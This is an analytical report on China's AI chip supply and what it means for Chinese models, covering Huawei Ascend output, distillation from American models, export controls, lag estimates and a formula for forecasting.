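The final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a new model. The rest goes to work such as testing designs and datasets, training small trial versions, and refining the model afterwards. Cunningham estimates that a whole programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the Ascend 950 class for much of a year. Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 950DTs would be enough for three to six such programmes, but only if nobody used the chips to serve customers.

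In practice, serving customers takes priority over research. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research, while "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026).

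Lin's account suggests that the chip shortage limits experiments most. Serving users brings in revenue and final training runs have release dates, so experiments probably get whatever chips are left. A few thousand more chips could then let researchers try ideas they now have to skip. Lin has a motive to blame a chip shortage, which is a more comfortable explanation for trailing OpenAI than weaker research. But he was in a good position to know how his own company uses its chips.

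A shortage of chips for serving users can be hard to see, because a company can switch to a smaller model instead of turning customers away. Cunningham estimates that the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek's founder reportedly mentioned could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, the company's smaller model, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Cunningham puts demand, excluding the free chat service, at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek could therefore serve every paying customer with the smaller model, but could serve them all with the larger one only if demand is near the bottom of that range. More chips would let it offer the larger model to more customers, which would improve their answers without any new training.

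Huawei's behaviour also points to a shortage. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips around the world because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Giving up foreign sales loses revenue, which makes this explanation more believable, even though a seller has an interest in making its product sound popular. The reported rise in 950DT prices also fits. This is good evidence that buyers want more Ascends at current prices, but weaker evidence that a shortage limits training, because many buyers, including DeepSeek, want Ascends mainly for running finished models.

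### How far behind are Chinese models?

If chips were a severe constraint, we might expect Chinese models to be far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a gap of about three months between open-weight and closed models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run it. Raschka measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

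Other tests give different results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American models on an index from Artificial Analysis and on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score and adjusts for each test's difficulty. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the ECI, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI has also calculated average gaps over longer periods.

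| Source | Test | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | ECI | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Task length | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months |
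| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, by Z.ai | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | ECI | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

In the table, K3's lag on one index is more than three times its lag on the other. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Developers can easily see and train for these skills. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old GPT model in early results.

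The cybersecurity gap may be wider for a similar reason, but it is less certain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 and the best American models at 171, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The comparison was also made before K3.1 Pro came out.

All these estimates of the gap leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said in January that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many models private. The open-weight comparisons also leave out closed Chinese models, though most leading Chinese developers publish their best models.

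Even a gap of three months doesn't establish whether chip supply holds back Chinese AI, because we don't know what Moonshot would have built with more chips. But so small a gap does show that something other than chips matters a great deal. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes just over two years. If the quality of a country's models depended only on its computing power, Chinese models would trail by about two years instead of the actual three to seven months.

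Chinese companies could be making up the difference in several ways. As followers, they know which ideas worked and can skip the failures. They also rent chips abroad and work hard to use fewer of them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply. This is an association, and ChatGPT's release a few weeks after the controls probably changed research priorities as well. If the controls did cause the shift, that suggests chips were scarce enough to change what researchers worked on, but the more this work succeeds, the less the scarcity limits Chinese AI.

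Plentiful chips don't guarantee a leading model either. Amazon, which has more than a million AI chips of its own design, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, in December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. In July, scaling01 found Google's models behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, although Google has far more computing power than any Chinese lab. By October a new Gemini model had brought Google close to the frontier again.

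Chinese progress had not visibly slowed by November. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, in about March 2027. Mythos Preview is almost level with Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 on Raschka's index at release. Because the two analysts use different indexes, this is only a rough check on the projection. Moonshot also trained K3.1 Pro before it could lose its rented chips.

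### Why would Beijing turn chips away?

Beijing's policy on Nvidia imports seems to be evidence against a serious shortage. According to a New York Times report that Parekh cites, Beijing was still blocking those imports in November and pressing companies to buy domestic chips. If Beijing thought its developers were desperate for chips, it would presumably let them buy some from Nvidia.

But the government and the developers want different things. Companies still want to buy the chips, or officials would not have to tell them to stop. Chinese companies took H200s when Beijing let some in, and they rented many more chips abroad. Beijing may well accept weaker models for a few years to give Huawei and SMIC a guaranteed market. In that case, developers would still be short of chips, but Beijing would be causing part of the shortage, and a change in US policy alone would not end it.

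### Software, money and talent

Other explanations for the gap predict different behaviour from a chip shortage. The table gives signs that could tell them apart.

| Explanation | Sign that it binds | Sign that chips bind instead |
|---|---|---|
| Software for domestic chips | Ascends stand idle while developers queue for Nvidia chips | Developers want more of both |
| Capital | Developers turn down chips at the market price | Developers have the money but can't find a seller |
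| Talent | Labs with similar numbers of chips produce very different models | The same researchers do better after getting more chips |
| Access to US models' answers | Every lab slows when American companies tighten safeguards | The labs that lose chips slow most |

Software matters for training. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western chips for more than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Huawei introduced its CANN software twelve years after Nvidia introduced CUDA. It sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them switch.

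Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it does roughly eight to ten times as much useful work in training. The additional factor of 1.6 to 2 comes from the Ascend's weaker software, slower communication and more frequent failures. Fixing all three would help training at most about as much as doubling the number of Ascends. That is a large gain, but American labs would still have several times as much computing power. Weak software also can't be the reason Huawei is unable to meet demand for the Ascends that customers already know how to use.

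Money looks like a weak explanation for models of K3's size. Moonshot's latest funding round reached $3.5 billion in mid-2026, according to the same article by Cunningham. He estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory complete a K3-sized run in five days, and The Business Times quotes a rental price of $7.72 an hour for the closely related B300 at the end of October:

50,000 × 5 × 24 × $7.72 ≈ $46 million

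Even if the rest of the programme cost five times as much, the total would be about $230 million. Parekh reports that Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the October price, that would have paid for about 2,200 chips for a year. Moonshot had apparently found the money and a supplier, so the obstacle was access to the chips. A lack of capital could still hold back much larger models, whose training might cost billions, or smaller companies that appeal less to investors.

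Talent is harder to separate from chips. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said at the January conference that Chinese teams were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but were unwilling to take risks on entirely new approaches. The cause may be cultural, as he suggested, but it may also be the shortage of chips, because a lab with few to spare has good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail.

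Moonshot's success suggests that talent makes a difference. Its K3 model scored well above Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, even though Alibaba is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips. The comparison is imperfect because K3 was newer and Alibaba needs many of its chips for customers. A chip shortage can also drive talent away. One researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training because of the new restrictions. If they leave, Chinese labs will lose skills that more chips could not quickly replace.

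### Training on American models' answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It could explain much of how Chinese labs stay close with fewer chips, because the answers contain the results of expensive training that somebody else paid for. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Neither the figure nor the accusation shows how much the answers improved K3, since a lab might collect millions of answers and find only a fraction useful.

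Progress figures don't settle whether chip supply holds back Chinese labs either. The scores of the two fastest-improving Chinese labs have risen faster than those of American labs since about autumn 2025, according to scaling01, who considers distillation one possible cause. But catching up is easier than leading, the labs may have trained for popular tests, and choosing only the two fastest makes the trend look steeper.

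The recent crackdown on distillation provides a better test. American companies began policing it much more aggressively in September, two months before the remote access rule took effect. Chinese researchers say the latest American models carry a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.ai then missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed the safeguards. The remote access rule can't explain much of that delay, because it took effect only that month and existing data centres still had time to obtain a licence. But the same source said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

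Moonshot and Z.ai may soon provide a clearer comparison. Both face the safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind schedule than Z.ai, lost access to chips is the more likely cause, whereas similar delays at both would make limits on distillation a more plausible explanation. Moonshot has meanwhile begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, which could hide some of the safeguards' effect.

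According to Parekh's summary of The Information, DeepSeek's researchers estimated the effect of distillation in internal discussions in October. They put the current gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months, and judged that it could widen to nine months if access to American models' answers closed completely. People speaking privately have less reason to exaggerate than a company lobbying for licences, but the researchers' method is unknown.

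The nine-month estimate describes what would happen if Chinese developers could no longer use distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. It is easy to mistake for a forecast about chips. For example, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) presents it alongside export controls and immature Chinese chips. But American companies can block distillation without reducing China's chip supply, and selling China more chips would not restore access to the answers.

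The two constraints affect each other. A lab that can't train on American models' answers has to write and check its own training examples, which means running its models for longer on more chips. The crackdown on distillation therefore makes each chip more valuable, and a lab that loses both distillation and chips could be set back more than the separate estimates suggest. The estimates of three months for distillation and six months for Moonshot's chips also shouldn't be added together, because the first is a gap between countries and the second is a delay at one company.

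tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China supplies itself (domestic chips, talent and data) from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. They are interested in what would happen if American labs deliberately slowed down. A Chinese lab that depends on distillation would soon run out of better answers to copy, so today's gap is a poor guide to how fast it could overtake.

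### What each side makes of the evidence

Supporters of export controls can accept that the gap is small and still argue that chips hold China back, because on their view Chinese labs have kept up by finding ways around the shortage. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation. Moonshot's expected delay also supports the argument. But the more distillation explains the small gap, the less chip controls can achieve on their own. Anthropic also competes directly with the companies it wants to restrict.

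Nvidia argues that China will manage without American chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." If that is true, refusing to sell costs Nvidia revenue and gains the United States little. Blablová and Rahman replied that China could train and run frontier models on its own chips, but at a cost high enough to leave it at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. They were too pessimistic about quantity, since they cited a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and Epoch AI later estimated twice that number. Their argument that China would be at a disadvantage has held up better. Cunningham estimates that a K3-sized training run that takes 50,000 GB300s five days would take the same number of Ascend 950DTs about seven weeks.

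Chinese developers disagree about their prospects and emphasize different chip problems. Speakers at the January conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20%, and one thought even that was optimistic. Yao was more hopeful, noting that Chinese companies had quickly become world leaders in electric cars, but he too said that China first needed better chipmaking. Lin complained of a more immediate problem, which was that Alibaba's existing chips were tied up serving customers.

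## Using uncertain supply figures in forecasts of AI capability

To forecast what Chinese developers could build, analysts have to estimate how much of the national chip supply's computing could go into a single model, and then how capable that model would be. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that China's Ascends could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, 20 times as many as the largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4. But dozens of developers share the chips, many of the chips run models for users instead of training new ones, and large Ascend clusters run well below their theoretical speed. Blablová and Rahman therefore thought the Ascends were probably not enough to create a leading model.

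### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run depends on six numbers:

operations = chips in use × developer's share × share of those chips on the run × utilisation × peak speed × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. The table gives illustrative values for a large Chinese developer in 2026. The first row is the sum of ChinaTalk's median estimates, including chips abroad, and the other rows are assumptions.

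| Step | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available to Chinese developers | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9–4.2 million |
| One developer's share | 10% | 5–20% |
| Share of those chips on the run | 20% | 10–40% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20–45% |

For a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the middle values give:

2,800,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 989 trillion × 7,800,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

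This is about five times Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are unrelated, the result is uncertain by a factor of 3.1 in either direction. Knowing the exact number of chips would only reduce that factor to 2.9. Better production figures therefore help much more with comparisons between countries than with forecasts about one company.

Forecasters still have more data on the number of chips than on any other step, although some chips that have been sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Of these, 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

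In September 2026, Huawei gave a rare figure for installed chips. Its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said customers had more than 1,000 SuperPoDs (large groups of closely connected chips) built from 910Cs, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). If each has 384 chips, like CloudMatrix384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, or about 296,000 H100e. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！* (董, 2026) gives the same count, but for SuperPoDs built from the newer 950. This looks like a mistake, because the 950 system Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, and 1,000 such systems would need almost as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

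Each developer's share of the chip supply is much better known for American labs than for Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American labs and no Chinese ones. It estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is about equal to the sum of ChinaTalk's medians for all the chips inside China. For DeepSeek, there is a leaked figure of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips and a reported order for ten times as many.

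Data on how developers divide their chips between training and other work also come mainly from OpenAI. In 2025 it used about half of its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve users. Most of the research half probably went to experiments, as it did in 2024. Chinese labs may have even less left for training if, as Alibaba's Lin Junyang said, meeting daily demand uses nearly all their computing power.

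The main Chinese figures for utilisation are Huawei's own claims. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*, reports that Huawei's new interconnect raises utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. Huawei also says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters. The two claims are consistent, because cutting training time by 43% would produce the whole gain, though a real system can't remove all communication. Huawei also cites a simulation with a 2.75-fold gain. If less communication were the only cause, communication would have to take at least 64% of training time.

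Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same number of operations, is the hardest step to forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows how unstable the relationship between compute and capability is. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

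### How many years is a 25-fold gap?

A ratio of computing power can be converted into time. Suppose that the leader's computing power grows by a factor g each year and the follower has 1/r as much. The leader was at the follower's level t years ago, where gᵗ = r. Taking logarithms gives:

lag = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth)

For Epoch AI's 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, with fourfold growth:

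ln(25) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 2.3 years

If Huawei made twice as much, the gap would be 12.5-fold and the lag would be 1.8 years. With fourfold annual growth, doubling Huawei's output shortens the lag by half a year, however large the gap is.

Fourfold growth is the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute (fourfold to sixfold). But a ratio of chip output should be paired with the growth rate of chip output, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.5-fold a year.

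| Annual growth | What is growing | Lag | Lag if Huawei's output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | Training compute, low end | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 5× | Training compute, current estimate | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power of chips sold | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |

By the estimate in the last row, Nvidia's output was at Huawei's present level 3.5 years ago. This is close to the "around four years" that Somala and Bye give for Huawei's lag in both chip performance and production. The other rows are based on the much more doubtful assumption that the gap in chip output carries over fully to training runs.

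The same 25-fold gap would mean a longer lag if training compute grew more slowly. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the gap would mean a lag of 2.5 years.

### Why Chinese models trail by only months

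The formula puts the best Chinese models years behind, while most comparisons put them three to seven months behind. One reason for the difference is that the 25-fold ratio compares only two chip companies, so it leaves out Cambricon's chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers already own or rent. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. With that ratio and fivefold annual growth, the formula gives a lag of 1.2 years.

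Using the total stock also reduces the effect of errors in the Huawei estimate. Huawei supplied roughly 0.68 million of the 2.8 million H100e. If it actually supplied twice as many, the total would be 24% higher and the lag would be less than two months shorter.

Comparing individual labs gives a similar result. The large Chinese developer in the example has 280,000 H100e, about a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which implies a lag of 1.3 years. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later.

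That still leaves a lag of more than a year unexplained. Better methods and training on American models' answers probably account for much of the difference. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3 took about a twentieth of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations. K3 came out a year after Grok 4 and was only months behind the frontier. The comparison is rough because the K3 figure may leave out later stages of training.

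The 2026 chip gap may also not have affected models yet. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, and customers then have to install the chips and train models on them. Many chips made in 2026 will contribute to models released in 2027 or later.

The formula is therefore more useful for estimating changes in the lag than the lag itself. Rhodium Group estimated that closing China's remaining routes to American chips would widen the US lead in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. At fivefold annual growth, that doubling adds about five months to the lag. A forecaster could add up to five months to the observed lag instead of replacing it with the formula's result. The observed lag is only 20–50% of the 15 months that the formula gives for the sevenfold gap, so if the same ratio applied to the change, the addition would be one to two and a half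 months.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI projects how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. This leaves out stockpiled and smuggled memory as well as the 950PR, so the projection starts from a gap of almost 200-fold in 2026. The gap is the product of two ratios, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

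2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT's expansion shrinks the first ratio, while the second grows as Nvidia moves to its Rubin Ultra chips. In 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The gap in memory bandwidth would narrow from 71-fold to 32-fold.

The ninefold advantage depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in a Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB and 38 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, while Huawei's planned Ascend 960 has 288 GB and 4 PFLOPS. On those figures, Nvidia's chip would have about 11 times as much computing power per gigabyte. With the 1 TB in earlier reports, it would have only 2.7 times as much. Nvidia is reportedly considering less memory because memory is scarce and expensive. Huawei could also put less memory in its chips, but it would then need more processor dies from SMIC for each gigabyte.

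Smuggling would not close the gap in this projection either. Epoch AI considers an implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year and 30% of the wafers go to HBM. Some estimates put that monthly capacity at 1.4 million. In the optimistic case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, so it would still be more than four years behind in output. Epoch AI calls this calculation far rougher than its others because of the assumption that Huawei makes only Ascend 980s, whose specifications are unknown.

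### Huawei's revised roadmap

Epoch AI based the detailed projection on Huawei's earlier roadmap, which put the Ascend 960 in late 2027. In September 2026 Wang announced that the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of that roadmap, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 970 and 980 remain due in 2028 and 2029.

Chips can be ready before the data centres that will use them are running. According to 董, Huawei will start selling the 960 SuperPoD only in the third quarter of 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

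Releasing the 960DT earlier would add little to total computing power while HBM is scarce. The chip performs 2 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, twice the rate of the 950DT, and has 288 GB of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). That is three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT, so the same supply of memory would provide a third less computing power if it went into 960DTs instead. Compared with the 144 GB version, it would provide the same computing power. The 960DT could still help developers by letting them train a model on fewer, more powerful chips.

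Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR will have twice the expected speed with 4-bit numbers. This helps with running models that can use 4-bit numbers, but H100e figures based on 8-bit speeds would not reflect the gain. Somala and Bye, who took the revision into account, describe a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly from better performance with low-precision numbers, and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

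### Stacking processor layers

Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack processor dies on top of each other. The transistors would stay as large as SMIC makes them now, but two layers would fit up to twice as many into the same area. Some signals would also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across one die. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

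Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its partly folded 2026 Kirin has 54% higher density, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. The power and speed gains come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

AI dies are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. At Epoch AI's assumed 70% yield for the Kirin, two dies bonded without testing would both work in 49% of cases. For a die of 800 mm², with a yield of 12%, the figure would be:

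0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4%

Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies before bonding, though bonding can still ruin good ones. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, and Chinese memory makers already use a similar technique.

Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030, so stacking is unlikely to change how much computing power Chinese developers have before then. Nvidia's Feynman chips will reportedly stack processor dies in 2028 on a much denser TSMC process, which would give them almost four times the transistor density of the unfolded Ascend 970.

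### The scenario of three million H200s

In December 2025 McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would each get 750,000 in the first year, enough to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. Later events made several of the scenario's assumptions out of date.

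| McGuire's premise | Later events |
|---|---|
| 3 million H200s in 2026 | Perhaps 80,000 in the quarter to October, after which Nvidia stopped shipping |
| Beijing refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic | Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington allowed the H200 |
| The largest data centre has the equivalent of 275,000 H200s | By November 2026 the largest had 1.5 million H100e |
| Huawei has nothing better than the H200 before late 2027 | Huawei promises the 960DT, which is slightly faster, for early 2027 |
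| Chinese companies can rent American chips | Large rentals need a licence under the November 2026 rule |

Adding 3 million H100e would have roughly doubled the 2.8 million available to Chinese developers, a difference of about five months in the lag formula. Roughly 80,000 H200s make a difference of about a week. McGuire's argument that large H200 sales would matter still holds, but forecasts for 2026 that included millions of these chips were far too high. A data centre with 750,000 H200s would now be half the size of the largest one, whereas earlier it would have been almost three times the size of the largest.

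### How AI timelines treat China

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability usually focus on American companies, so they treat China mainly as a competitor that could catch up. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research. Critics objected that the chip production section of its compute forecast ignored China. Huawei announced CloudMatrix384 a week after *AI 2027* came out, which seemed to make the omission more serious.

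For its scenario forecast, the AI Futures Project estimated China's total computing power, including domestic chips, legal imports and smuggled chips, and concluded that China would be well behind in 2027. It explained in a follow-up post that the estimate includes Huawei chips made by TSMC. It expects SMIC still to be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial.

The critics had a fair point about presentation, since readers need to see Chinese production separately to judge what a higher figure would change. But CloudMatrix384 showed that Huawei could connect many chips, and its early chips relied on foreign dies and memory, so it is weak evidence of how many chips China can make. New Chinese factories would also have little time to affect a scenario set in 2027 and 2028.

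Chinese chip production matters much more if advanced AI arrives later. By the 2030s China might have its own EUV machines, and American companies might run short of electricity. A forecaster who moves the expected date of advanced AI from 2028 to 2035 should also reconsider China's share of computing power.

The Chinese government could also pool chips in one project faster than factories can make them. If a project received half of the available chips instead of a tenth, it would have five times as much computing power, equivalent to a year of growth in training compute. Doubling all of Huawei's past output would be equivalent to less than two months of that growth. An estimate of national supply can't show whether such a project is likely.

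### Rules for forecasters

Forecasters should give a range for every step and carry those ranges through to the result. A single figure for Chinese production leaves out the much larger uncertainty about who holds the chips and how they use them. The final range has to be wider if errors in several steps could be correlated.

It also helps to label every figure as a flow or a stock. Huawei's 880,000 H100e for 2026 is a flow, the amount it makes in a year. The 2.8 million available to Chinese developers is a stock, built up over several years. Dividing one by the other does not give a market share. A large change in the flow also takes time to affect the stock.

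Forecasters should state in advance which observations would change their forecasts. The table lists some for 2027. The estimated effects in months are based on fivefold growth, a stock of 2.8 million H100e and the assumption that changes in chip supply carry over fully to models, so they are probably upper limits.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| BIS refuses nearly all licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chinese lag up to 3 months longer |
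| Nvidia resumes sales and delivers 1 million H200s | Up to 2 months shorter |
| Beijing gives half of China's chips to one project | Up to a year shorter for that project |
| Huawei ships hundreds of thousands of 960DTs with Chinese HBM | Raise the forecasts of memory supply |
| A developer completes a run above 10²⁶ operations on Ascends | Raise the assumed utilisation, or the developer's share of chips |
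| The chip gap doubles, but Chinese models stay three to seven months behind through 2028 | Give chip supply less weight |
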